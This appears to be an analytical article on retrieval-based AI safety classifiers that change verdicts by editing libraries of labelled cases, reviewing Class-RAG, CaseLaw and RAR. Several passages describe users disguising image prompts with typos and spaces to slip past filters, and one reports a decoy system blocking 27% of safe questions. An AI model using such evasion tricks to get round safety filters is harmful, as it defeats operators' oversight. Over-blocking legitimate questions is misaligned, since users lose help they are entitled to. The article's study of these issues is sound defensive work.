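# Classifying AI outputs by retrieving labelled past examples when policies change

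## How a classifier decides by looking up past examples

A safety classifier, which developers also call a guardrail, is a program that labels an AI system's inputs and outputs, for example as safe or unsafe. In the usual set-up, which *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) formalizes, the classifier receives a user's prompt together with the model's response and labels each one. The surrounding system then shows the response, withholds it or passes it to a person. The policy is the standard that separates allowed from forbidden content, whether or not it is written down.

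Some classifiers judge a new item by retrieving similar past items with recorded verdicts. Each stored item and its verdict form a case, and the editable collection of cases is called a case library. An operator who wants different verdicts can edit the library without changing the model, which is attractive mainly because policies change often.

### Why the policy keeps moving

The changelog at the foot of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026, and the current version took effect on November 20, 2026. Some entries only reorganise the document, but others change what a classifier would have to catch. For example, the oldest entry clarifies that customers may not build tools that generate tweets and Instagram posts, which the current list of prohibited uses does not mention. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes that company's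 revisions to user feedback, changes to its products, regulation and its own enforcement priorities.

Regulation can make the correct label depend on the user's location and age. From January 1, 2027, a New York law forbids chatbots to flatter users under 18 or to present themselves to them as human, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The ban on flattery does not cover adults. Policies can also loosen. In January 2025, Meta relaxed its rules on hate speech and misinformation, and Mark Zuckerberg said its filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything, according to Kayyali's *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025).

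A guardrail can also miss harms that nobody had prepared for. The security company Sangfor put a guardrail into production on March 30, 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) lists three categories of harmful content that the guardrail had not covered and that got past it between April and June: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could cause physical harm, and help with gambling.

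Whether content counts as unsafe can depend heavily on the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) applied five policies to the same 62 pairs of images, and the share of unsafe images ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest.

### Three places to keep a policy

Most classifiers store the policy in their weights, the numerical parameters set during training. The developer collects labelled examples and trains the model until its verdicts match the labels. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for instance, learned from 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses, according to *TRACE* (2026). Nobody can read the policy in the weights. To change it, the developer has to gather new labels, retrain, test and redeploy. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system from Meta, estimates that this typically takes several days to weeks.

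A policy can also stay as written text that a language model, called a policy-reading classifier, reads along with each item. In March 2026, OpenAI released policies of this kind for teenage users, written as prompts that developers can give to a model (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens*, 2026). *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference as a shift from asking whether something is hate speech to asking whether it violates the hate speech policy. An edit to the text takes effect at once. However, *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that a small change to the prompt's wording or layout can alter verdicts on unchanged content, and that the same prompt run twice on the same borderline item can give two answers. The objection is fair, though Lu, Li and colleagues have an interest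 in it because they built a competing system.

In a case library, the policy is the pattern formed by the labels, and no written rule states it. The operator changes the policy by relabelling, adding or deleting cases. Chen and colleagues say a change takes minutes to hours, depending on how fast the library's search index rebuilds. That figure leaves out the human work of deciding which labels should change, which can take longer. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) explains that experts at Pinterest relabel a whole reference set under the new guidelines before the company modifies any of its enforcement systems.

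Real systems mix the three. Class-RAG retrieves cases but passes them to a language model trained on safety data, so part of its policy is stored in that model's weights. Even a system that only counts labels needs a trained model to determine which cases are similar, and editing the library doesn't change how that model measures similarity.

### The lookup, step by step

The classifier first turns the new item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A trained model called an encoder produces this list, which is often hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and gives items with similar meanings similar lists. The operator runs the same encoder on every stored case in advance.

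Only what goes into the encoder can influence the result. For example, the New York law also restricts a chatbot from bringing up health information that a minor shared more than 12 hours earlier. Two replies can have the same wording when only one of them breaks that rule. If the operator embeds the reply alone, both will have the same embedding and the same neighbours. The operator would have to include the user's age and the time of the disclosure in the item, or handle them with some other check.

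Next comes the comparison. The commonest measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, so only direction counts. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products sum to 24 and each length is 5, which gives 24/25 = 0.96, a close match. For a = (3, 4) and c = (4, −3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0. Class-RAG uses straight-line distance instead, but the choice often makes no difference. When every embedding has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(a, b), so both measures rank the cases in the same order.

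The classifier then fetches the k most similar cases, where k is the retrieval depth. A single mislabelled case can decide the verdict when k = 1, but a large k brings in cases that have little to do with the item. A big library also needs approximate search, which is much faster than comparing the item with every case but occasionally misses one of the most similar cases.

The fetched cases may still be irrelevant. Instructions for making a bomb and a news report about a bombing share much of their vocabulary, but most policies treat them very differently. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, call embedding distance a "reasonable proxy" for relevance, which seems about right. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, warn that a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible. But they also note that anyone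 can inspect the neighbours to see which cases led to a wrong verdict.

What remains is to get from the fetched cases to a verdict, and designs differ most here.

- **The cases vote.** The commonest label among the k cases wins. Statisticians call this k-nearest-neighbour classification, and CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues built for user posts on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, is a version of it.
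- **A language model reads the cases.** The model receives the new item with the retrieved cases and their labels, and gives its own verdict. Class-RAG works this way on prompts for image generators.
- **A person or a model selects the cases that apply.** In Chen and Zhang's case law grounding, which they tried on Reddit comments and other social media posts, the decider marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that does not apply, and the labels of the chosen precedents point to the verdict.

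In practice, these methods differ in how strictly the stored labels determine the verdict. A vote counts the labels, so an operator can work out beforehand how an edit will affect the verdict on any given item. A language model that reads the cases may go against all of their labels. Selection lies between the two, and how strictly it follows the labels depends on whether the precedents are binding, meaning that their labels must determine the new verdict, or serve only as examples for whoever decides.

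### A small example

Suppose a chatbot has written a reply telling a user which team to bet on in tonight's football match. The policy so far allows betting tips. The five most similar cases in an invented library look like this:

| Case | Stored reply | Similarity | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tips on which horse to back in a race | 0.91 | safe | **unsafe** |
| B | A link to a casino site that skips age checks | 0.86 | unsafe | unsafe |
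| C | An explanation of how bookmakers set odds | 0.83 | safe | safe |
| D | Advice on getting round a ban from betting shops | 0.74 | unsafe | unsafe |
| E | A match preview that never mentions betting | 0.70 | safe | safe |

With k = 3, the classifier takes a majority vote of the labels on cases A, B and C. The vote is two to one for safe, so the reply goes through. The operator then forbids betting tips. Case A is a betting tip, so its label changes to unsafe. Case C keeps its label because explaining odds is still allowed. The encoder, the similarities and the reply have not changed, but the vote is now two to one for unsafe.

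The edit affects only items that have case A among their nearest cases. Relabelling case E would not have changed the decision on this reply, because E is not among its three nearest. The edit can also affect too many items. A newspaper-style summary of tipsters' predictions might have A and B among its three nearest cases, and it would now be classified as unsafe whether or not the operator meant to forbid it. The operator can fix this by adding a summary of that kind labelled safe. If the library holds nothing close to an item, the classifier still retrieves k cases and counts their votes, unless the operator sets a minimum similarity below which it sends the item to a person instead of labelling it, which is called abstention.

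### What theory promises

Judging things by their likeness to known things is an old idea. Chen and Shah trace it to the *Book of Optics*, in which the scholar Alhazen used it in the early 11th century to explain how people recognise what they see. In 1966 a student, Peter Hart, asked Thomas Cover at Stanford whether copying the nearest neighbour's label had any good theoretical properties. Cover and Hart (1967) published the answer in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*.

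Their yardstick is the Bayes error, R*, the lowest error rate that any decision rule could reach with the same information about each item. It is above zero whenever items that look identical to the classifier can carry different labels. Let R be the error rate of the rule that copies the label of the single nearest case, in the limit as the number of cases grows without end. For two labels, Cover and Hart proved that

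R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

so copying one neighbour is at most twice as bad as the best possible rule.

Let η be the probability that an item just like the new one is labelled unsafe. The best rule guesses the likelier label and errs with probability r, the smaller of η and 1 − η. As the library grows, the nearest case gets closer to the new item. If η varies smoothly, near neighbours have nearly the same odds, so the nearest case's label becomes in effect a second, independent draw with the same odds as the new item's. Copying that label fails when the two draws differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η) = 2r(1 − r). Averaging over all items gives the bound. If annotators split 90 to 10 on every item, the best rule errs 10% of the time and the copying rule 18%. If annotators agree on every item, both error rates are zero. Letting a larger odd number of neighbours vote brings the limiting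 error rate closer to R*, the best rule's average error rate.

This theorem does not directly apply to a working library, for two reasons. It describes what happens as the number of cases grows without bound, but a real library is finite, and when embeddings have many dimensions the nearest case may be rather far away. More importantly here, the theorem assumes that the cases and the new items are all independent draws from one fixed distribution. *Universal consistency of the $k$-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2025) still makes this assumption.

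### How a new policy and a new harm break the assumption

When the policy changes, the same kinds of items keep arriving, but some now deserve a different label. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, call this posterior drift. Suppose, as an ideal case, that every verdict is clear-cut and a revision reverses a fifth of them, the share of labels that changed across the 50,000 posts Lu and colleagues compiled. Before the revision, the copying rule's error tends to zero as the library grows. Afterwards, if nobody updates the library, the error tends to 20%, and adding more cases with old labels does not lower that limit.

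Cai and Wei proved that old labels can still help after a drift, as a smaller number of new labels would, provided that the more likely label for each item stays the same. This condition could hold when a policy change only makes annotators more or less certain. It fails when the change reverses the verdict on an item. The old cases near that item then support the wrong label, and someone has to relabel or remove them.

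When a new harm appears, the items change but the right label for any given item does not, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, if a library has no cases of help with gambling, one of the categories that got past Sangfor's guardrail, the most similar examples to a reply that recommends a betting site might be recommendations of other websites, all correctly labelled safe. Relabelling would not help, because the existing labels are right. According to *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), a standard statistical remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the old examples that resemble the new items, but that cannot help where there are no such examples. The operator has to notice that the harm exists and then add cases of it.

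A new kind of image and a new rule about it can arrive together, as with the European Union's ban on AI systems that undress people in photographs. The ban has a deadline of December 2, 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*. A library of labelled examples would probably need new cases for these images and a review of its older labels on edited photographs.

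### Measuring whether it works

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when unsafe items are rare. If 10 items in 1,000 are unsafe, a classifier that calls everything safe is 99% accurate and catches nothing. Experiments on moderation therefore tend to report other measures:

- **Precision** is the share of the items a classifier flags as unsafe that really are unsafe.
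- **Recall** is the share of the truly unsafe items that the classifier flags.
- **Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** summarises, in one number up to 1, how high precision stays as the operator lowers the threshold for flagging and recall rises.

Chen and colleagues chose AUPRC for Class-RAG because it focuses on the unsafe class, which makes it suitable for unbalanced data. A classifier that guesses at random gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of unsafe items in the test set. A score of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance when half the items are unsafe, but very good when only one in a hundred is.

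## Class-RAG: Meta's library of safe and unsafe prompts

Much of the later work on editable case libraries starts from Class-RAG, which a group at Meta published in October 2024 and revised that December. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching relevant text and giving it to a language model along with the question. Class-RAG screens prompts for image generators, so its experiments test inputs to AI systems rather than outputs. All of the inputs are in English.

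Chen and colleagues call the main idea semantic hotfixing. A hotfix is an urgent repair to software that is already running. If users find a phrasing that gets gory images past the classifier, the operator can add a few such prompts to the library, labelled unsafe. The classifier should then also catch prompts that mean much the same in other words, which a list of banned words can't do. Several products can share one model and keep separate libraries, which Chen and colleagues expect to cost less than building a model for each.

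### How Meta chose the cases

The cases come from CoPro, a dataset that *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) introduced, built around 723 harmful concepts. A language model wrote unsafe image prompts about each concept, then rewrote every prompt to remove the harmful concept and keep the rest. In the paper's example, a man who gets murdered becomes a man who gets kissed. Liu and colleagues used the pairs to train a filter that compares each prompt with a list of forbidden concepts. Operators could already edit that list without retraining the filter, before Class-RAG. Meta's change was to store whole prompts, both safe and unsafe, instead of only the names of forbidden concepts.

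CoPro's training set has 61,128 prompts, far more than Meta wanted in the library. For each concept, Chen and colleagues sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups embeddings around central points, and kept the prompt at the centre of each. They did the same with the unsafe prompts. This left 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe cases, a total of 7,050, or about one training prompt in nine. Clustering keeps the cases more varied than a random sample, which would contain many near-copies. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, then wrote a short explanation for each label.

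Some of the labels are strange. In one of the paper's illustrations, an unsafe case describes a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel, and a safe case describes a surgeon's "confident hand" manoeuvring one. The explanation stored with the unsafe case is that surgery might trigger or glorify self-harm. It is hard to imagine a policy that would allow one of these prompts and forbid the other. The likely cause is that the model used to make CoPro had to write something unsafe about every concept, including those that lead naturally to harmless scenes. In another illustration, the explanation stored with an unsafe case is just an error message.

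### How the classifier uses them

Class-RAG keeps safe and unsafe cases in separate sub-libraries. An encoder called DRAGON RoBERTa turns the new prompt into an embedding, and the system fetches the two nearest cases from each sub-library. Since this always returns two safe and two unsafe cases, a vote would always tie, so a language model has to classify the prompt by comparing it with the four cases.

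That model is Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the CoPro training prompts. Each training example contained a prompt and its four nearest cases, followed by the correct label, the cases that supported it and a short argument. Because the label comes first, the deployed model saves time by producing only one token (a word or part of one). The probability it gives to "unsafe" becomes the score. Since it stops before the argument, the classifier gives no reason of its own for a verdict.

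The system sets no minimum similarity for the cases it retrieves, so it always shows the model four, however irrelevant. In one example from the paper, the prompt was about a clock tower, with stray spaces inserted to disguise the words. The unsafe cases retrieved were about an old man telling stories and an "old fart" with a cane, and the safe ones were about a dancer at a festival and a giggling child.

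On CoPro's own test prompts, Class-RAG reached an AUPRC of 1.000. So did Llama-3-8B when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it without retrieval, so the library could not improve the score. A perfect score on labels like those of the two surgeons is also a little suspicious. The models may have learned to recognise traces that the rewriting left in the safe prompts, as well as harmful content. The library helped somewhat when the researchers disguised the test prompts with typing errors, extra spaces and similar changes. Averaged over the original prompts and eight altered versions, Class-RAG scored 0.938 and the model without retrieval scored 0.908.

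### Adding cases from a new source

In the more important experiment, Chen and colleagues tested prompts from elsewhere, using I2P++, which combines unsafe prompts from one source with safe texts from another.

The unsafe part is I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts by real users of image generators. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected them for *Safe Latent Diffusion* from Lexica, a website that stores generated images with their prompts. They searched it for 26 words and phrases connected with harms such as violence and self-harm, and took the prompts behind up to 250 images for each. The search matched images rather than the text of the prompts, so the prompts often look innocent. An automatic toxicity detector flagged only 1.5% of them. When they were run through the image generator Stable Diffusion, the researchers' image classifiers classified 39% of the results as inappropriate.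 Many prompts that count as unsafe in I2P++ therefore produce acceptable images most of the time.

The safe part consists of 25,014 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Chen and colleagues assumed that all the captions are safe. Unsafe prompts make up about 16% of the total, so random guessing would score about 0.16.

With only its original library, Class-RAG scored 0.229, not much better than guessing. Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 cases from outside CoPro (991 safe and 700 unsafe), and the score rose to 0.791 without retraining. On Unsafe Diffusion, a smaller set of prompts that is more like CoPro, the score rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

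These are large gains, but the added cases came from the same datasets as the test items. Chen and colleagues split I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion into a validation set (30%) and a test set (70%), and drew the new cases from the validation set. The new cases therefore included prompts that the same search had found on the same website as the test prompts, and captions from the same photo collection. The experiment shows that a library can quickly be extended to cover a source the operator has already sampled, but not that it can catch a harm nobody foresaw, since the operator would have no sample to draw on. Meta also picked the 1,691 added cases by clustering 9,264 labelled texts, so the experiment involved more labelling than the number of added cases suggests.

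Part of the gain may have little to do with detecting harm. All the unsafe items in I2P++ are prompts for an image generator and almost all the safe ones are photo captions, so a classifier can do well by telling the two kinds of writing apart. Earlier results on this dataset suggest that surface features matter a great deal. When Liu and colleagues used CLIP, a standard encoder, to score prompts by their similarity to forbidden concepts, they got 0.299 on a measure where random guessing gets 0.5, because the unsafe prompts tended to score as less similar to those concepts than the captions did. A better test would have used harmless prompts by the same users as its safe items.

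Leakage is a related worry. COCO has about five captions for each photograph, and unless Meta kept them together, a test caption could have a near-duplicate among the texts from which the new cases were drawn. *RAG-Safe* (Salinas-Medina and Liu, 2026) prevents this in its own test by keeping every paraphrase on the same side of the split as its original. In that test, conventional moderation systems with retrieval consistently missed unsafe content, whether they used commercial or open-source models. The test didn't include Class-RAG, but the results suggest that the 0.791 may be optimistic for new material.

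Chen and colleagues also did not fine-tune a model on the 9,264 validation texts, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding cases works as well as retraining on the same data. Retraining would have taken little computing, since the original fine-tuning took less than 3.5 hours of GPU time. The days or weeks that Meta wants to save must therefore go mostly on collecting labels, experimenting and testing, and a library shortens only the last two.

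### More cases and more examples

Chen and colleagues also varied how many outside cases they added. They made the smaller libraries by clustering the 1,691 cases again and keeping fewer centres. The averages in the table cover the original texts and the eight altered versions.

| Outside cases added | I2P++, original texts | I2P++, average | Unsafe Diffusion, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
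| 212 | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.634 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.685 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.791 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

(In one place the paper prints the I2P++ average for the full library as 0.912. That is a mistake. The nine scores listed above it average about 0.68, and the text gives 0.677.)

The first 212 cases bring more than half of the total improvement on I2P++. This is encouraging for an operator who needs a quick fix, but these cases were well chosen, and an operator in a hurry would have to use whatever came in. Performance shows no sign of levelling off, and the last doubling, from 850 to 1,691 cases, added more than either of the two before it. Chen and colleagues conclude that improving the classifier by enlarging the library takes few resources, because extra cases need only storage and indexing. That seems right if the source of the cases keeps sending similar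 prompts. If the prompts change, old cases may stop being useful, and the experiment doesn't test for that.

They then kept the full library and changed the number of cases that the model sees with each prompt, always half safe and half unsafe:

| Cases shown to the model | I2P++, original texts | I2P++, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 | 0.303 |
| 2 | 0.795 | 0.632 |
| 4 | 0.791 | 0.677 |
| 6 | 0.838 | 0.715 |
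| 8 | 0.839 | 0.721 |

One safe and one unsafe case give nearly all of the benefit on the original texts. More cases help mainly with the altered texts, and going from six to eight adds almost nothing. Each extra case also increases the computation needed for every classification, because the model has more text to process.

The model did worse with irrelevant cases from the original library than with no cases, even though Chen and colleagues had trained it to expect cases with every prompt. On I2P++, it scored 0.377 without cases and 0.229 with four from the original library. On Unsafe Diffusion, it scored 0.959 without cases and 0.917 with the original ones. These results are in the top rows of the two tables, but the paper does not discuss them.

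This matters for new harms because the library may mislead the classifier until the operator adds cases of them. The operator could address this by requiring a minimum similarity, so that the model gets no cases when none in the library are close. Whether this would work depends on how well the encoder distinguishes cases that are similar from those that are only the most similar available.

### Reversing every label

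An operator who edits a library wants the classifier's verdicts to change with it. To measure how far they do, Chen and colleagues reversed the label, safe or unsafe, on each of the original 7,050 cases. They deleted the explanations, which would have contradicted the new labels, and ran the CoPro test prompts again. The share of verdicts that reversed could range from none, if the cases had no influence, to all, if they fully determined the verdicts.

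Class-RAG changed the classification from safe to unsafe for 8,142 of 8,184 safe prompts (99.49%), but from unsafe to safe for only 1,115 of 9,076 unsafe prompts (12.29%).

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the safety training that Llama 3 had received before they used it. They think this training taught the model to avoid harmful responses and that the model memorised what unsafe content looks like, so it keeps calling such content unsafe however the cases are labelled. This is plausible, but they tried only one base model. Repeating the test with a model that never had safety training would settle the question fairly easily. The percentages also depend on the threshold for calling a prompt unsafe. With a higher threshold, more unsafe prompts would probably have switched to safe and fewer safe ones to unsafe, but this seems unlikely to close a gap this wide.

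An operator could therefore use this library to tighten a policy far more easily than to loosen it. In the surgeon example, if Meta decided that scenes of surgery are acceptable, someone would relabel the surgical cases as safe. At the rate in this experiment, the classifier would still block about seven out of eight of the surgical prompts it blocked before. The real rate could be better, because relabelling one topic is a much less unusual edit than reversing a whole library, and surgery is hardly the sort of content that safety training targets. The paper doesn't test an edit as small as one topic, but it acknowledges that the system "struggles with safe examples" and lists this as a problem for future work.

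Platforms often need to loosen their rules, as Meta did a few weeks after the Class-RAG paper's last revision. Class-RAG also did badly when Lu and colleagues later tested it as a baseline for their own system. Its average precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0% after a policy change that moved some posts to lower risk levels. This drop fits the pattern, although it is unclear from their paper whether they relabelled Class-RAG's library first.

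Until someone fixes this, a cautious reading is that Class-RAG's examples are strong evidence for blocking and weak evidence for allowing. That may suit an emergency, when the operator wants to stop something, but it suits a general policy change much less, because most revisions forbid some things and permit others.

### Retests and systems built on the idea

Wu, Lu and Mou (2026), in *CARO*, tested Class-RAG on posts from Chinese social platforms, which they sorted into five harmful categories and one harmless one. They rebuilt it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The unmodified model scored 64.3 on average, and Class-RAG raised that to 75.5. Plain fine-tuning on labelled posts scored 84.2, and Wu and colleagues' own system scored 89.2. At least on these posts, this contradicts Meta's finding that retrieval beats fine-tuning alone.

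Wu and colleagues attribute Class-RAG's lower score to its fixed pool of stored examples, which may not contain a good comparison for a given post. Their own system learns to generate comparable cases. But a plain fine-tuned model also learned from a fixed set of posts and still beat Class-RAG by almost nine points, so the fixed pool can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues also built the top-scoring system, and people usually tune their own system more carefully than the baselines.

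The policy stayed the same throughout the test. The two better systems have no library, so they would need retraining if the policy changed. The result suggests that a system with an editable library can be considerably less accurate while the policy stays the same. Fine-tuning might therefore suit an operator whose policy changes twice a year better than one who faces new tricks every week.

Google has applied a similar idea to advertisements. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, describe a system in which a language model reads retrieved examples and added reasoning to enforce the company's ad policies. They report that it can act on a new pattern of violations within days. Meta's figure of "minutes to hours" is shorter, but it leaves out the human work, which Google's may include.

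*RAR* (Buonocore and Parimbelli, 2025) avoids Class-RAG's biggest weakness, that a language model's safety training can overrule the library, by removing the language model from the decision. The system is for chatbots that already look up documents to answer questions. The operator adds decoy documents that describe malicious intentions and flags them. If a user's question retrieves enough flagged documents, or ranks one of them first, the system can reject the question before it reaches the chatbot. The operator can loosen the policy by deleting a decoy or raising the threshold.

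They tested this on a tenth of the questions from each subtopic of HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 questions on ten broad academic topics, after holding those questions back. The system blocked 88.8% of the unsafe questions, compared with 69.4% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which relied on its own training to refuse. But it also blocked 27% of the safe questions, while Claude blocked about 7%. The decoys work well for identifying a question's subject but poorly for identifying what the user wants with it, and identifying that intent is roughly what the language model adds in Class-RAG.

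The test has the same limitation as Meta's. Buonocore and Parimbelli had a language model write a decoy for each of the dataset's 98 subtopics, so every unsafe test question belonged to a subtopic the library already covered. They acknowledge that coverage is the system's main weakness and suggest searching real user logs for malicious questions that the decoys miss.

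## CaseLaw: adapting to a changed policy by relabelling cases

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues at Xiaohongshu published CaseLaw (titled *Case as Judge* in another version), which classifies content by a vote over the labels of retrieved cases, without using a language model to judge them. An operator adapts to a new policy by relabelling the cases. The experiments use posts and comments by people, plus prompts for image generators, so they don't test the method on AI outputs.

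The main experiment concerns posts that set men and women against each other. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove content that "incites gender antagonism", according to ZENIT's *Chinese government announces ban on online and AI content that discourages marriage* (2026). Such posts are a hard test for a method based on similarity because they often use sarcasm or generalisation and contain no openly abusive words.

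### From a post to a vote

A post may contain text, pictures, video and sound. Software first transcribes any speech and reads any text in the images. A model called NoteCap, which Lu and colleagues trained on 100,000 annotated posts, then writes a structured summary. The summary quotes the passages most likely to matter to a moderator, typically six to eight, and gives the post's main claim, topic, subtopic and type of expression.

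In one of the paper's examples, a woman says a man slapped her during an argument in a car, and warns others to stay away from violent men. NoteCap keeps her sentences about the slap and her question that begins "are all men". It records the topic as marriage and family, the subtopic as domestic violence and the type of expression as a complaint. An ordinary summary might have dropped the question, which is the part most likely to count as antagonism.

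An encoder turns the summary into an embedding, and the system fetches the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000. NoteCap and the encoder are not retrained when the policy changes.

Each case has one of four labels (Safe, Low-risk, Mid-risk or High-risk), a written reason and its own similarity threshold. If s is the cosine similarity between case i and the new post, and τ is the threshold stored with that case, the case votes only when

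sᵢ ≥ τᵢ

The system assigns the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, it picks the one whose voting cases have the higher average similarity. A moderator decides when no case reaches its threshold or when the averages are also equal.

Lu and colleagues chose the thresholds using a separate set of 5,000 labelled posts. For each case, they looked for a threshold that catches many violating posts without flagging many safe ones. Cases whose risk is only implied get higher thresholds, because a loose resemblance to one of them is weak evidence of a violation.

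Here is an invented example with four retrieved cases:

| Case | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | High-risk | yes |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | High-risk | no |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | Safe | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.75 | Safe | yes |

Without thresholds, the vote would be tied at two each, and High-risk would win because its cases have a higher average similarity (0.895, against 0.82 for the safe cases). With thresholds, case 2 is not counted, so the verdict is Safe by two votes to one.

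The rule ignores that the four labels form a scale. Suppose all 16 cases vote, with six for Safe, four for Low-risk, three for Mid-risk and three for High-risk. The verdict is Safe, although ten cases voted for some level of risk. A platform that worries more about missed violations could first count the votes for all three risky labels together, and choose among those labels only if they outnumber the Safe votes.

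### The policy-change test

Lu and colleagues built a benchmark called MFO-RedNotes from 50,000 public posts, which twenty expert moderators labelled. They used 40,000 posts for training and the case library, 5,000 for validation (including setting the thresholds) and 5,000 for testing.

The policy change was a simulation. Content-safety experts wrote four exemptions, and a post that met one of them moved to a lower risk level:

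- The post expresses painful feelings without hostility, such as regret over a lost relationship.
- It offers a constructive view, for example a story of a couple who came to understand each other.
- It gives legal or safety information and doesn't connect it to real events or public controversies.
- It describes one individual factually and doesn't generalise to men or women.

The exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts, a fifth of the total. The posts themselves stayed the same.

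The table gives precision and recall, in percent, averaged over the four levels. "Fixed few-shot" is a language model given retrieved cases with their old labels, and "zero-shot" is one given information about the policy but no cases. Llama Guard is Meta's general-purpose safety classifier.

| System | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 |
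| Class-RAG | 79.5 | 66.0 | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 |
| Fixed few-shot | 64.9 | 54.1 | 64.9 | 53.8 |
| Llama Guard | 58.8 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 50.1 |
| Zero-shot | 49.8 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 46.1 |

CaseLaw's lead over Class-RAG grew from about five points to about 17. But its recall on High-risk posts fell from 90.1% to 83.8%, a drop the averages don't show. Its recall on Mid-risk posts rose from 81.0% to 85.4%.

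### Did the other systems get the new labels?

The comparison after the policy change is fair only if the other systems also had a chance to adapt. Fixed few-shot didn't, by design. An operator can edit Class-RAG's library as easily as CaseLaw's, and could retrain the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, but Lu and colleagues don't report doing either.

Rough arithmetic suggests that Class-RAG and the fine-tuned model didn't adapt to the new policy. Class-RAG was right on 78.6% of posts before the change. If it kept giving its old verdicts, it would still be right on 0.8 × 78.6 = 62.9% of all posts, because four-fifths of the labels are unchanged. On the other fifth, it would be right only where an old mistake happened to match the new label, which adds at most 0.2 × 21.4 = 4.3 points. Its score should therefore be between 63% and 67%, and its recall was 66.1%. The same calculation gives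 61% to 66% for the fine-tuned model, whose recall was 65.6%. CaseLaw would have scored 67% to 70% with old labels, but it scored 82.8%, so relabelling clearly worked.

(This treats average recall as if it were accuracy, and assumes that the posts whose labels changed were about as hard as the others.)

Another possible explanation for Class-RAG's score is that Lu and colleagues relabelled its library, but its language model ignored the more lenient labels, as it mostly did in the label-reversal test by Chen and colleagues. All four exemptions loosen the policy, so the score would be about the same under either explanation.

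The five-point lead under the original policy is therefore better evidence for CaseLaw's design than the 17-point lead after the change. To find out how much the design helps with adaptation, someone would have to give Class-RAG the same relabelled cases and retrain the fine-tuned model on the same revised labels. Testing a strong policy-reading classifier with the four exemptions in its prompt would also help. The zero-shot model comes closest to this, but its prompt may not have included the exemptions, and it was right only about half the time even before the change.

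The test also leaves out changes that make a policy stricter. Voting would probably still work for these, since it counts labels the same way whichever direction they changed, but a stricter rule might depend on details that the summaries don't record.

 

Retraining may be faster than assumed, which would weaken the case for relabelling. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes KuaiMod, a moderation system that the rival video platform Kuaishou retrains every day. The platform collects videos on which the model's verdict conflicts with users' reactions, has people decide the right labels, and trains the model on a few hundred of these. In live trials, the rate of user reports fell by 24% in one part of the app and 19% in another. But these daily updates mostly keep up with new trends, and nobody has shown that a few hundred examples would be enough when a new policy changes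 a fifth of all labels.

### Who relabelled the library

People did the labelling, and the paper reports neither their hours nor the cost. The 20 moderators worked in five rounds. In each round, a random tenth of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95%. They also recorded whether an exemption applied to each post and why.

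If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed a new label. Relabelling them at 30 seconds each would take about 67 hours. But someone has to find those cases first, and checking the whole library at the same speed would take about 333 hours, or two working days for 20 people. A large platform could afford this, but it would take much longer than updating the search index.

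Lu and colleagues suggest a way to find the affected cases with less work. The operator embeds some example posts that the new rule covers, retrieves the cases nearest to them, and adds any that a keyword search finds. Moderators then inspect only these candidates. The method sounds sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the moderators had annotated every post for the exemptions and the researchers already knew which labels had to change. If a search found 70% of the 8,000 affected cases, 2,400 would keep outdated labels and still be used to classify new posts. An operator would need to know how many cases the search misses, and the paper doesn't report this.

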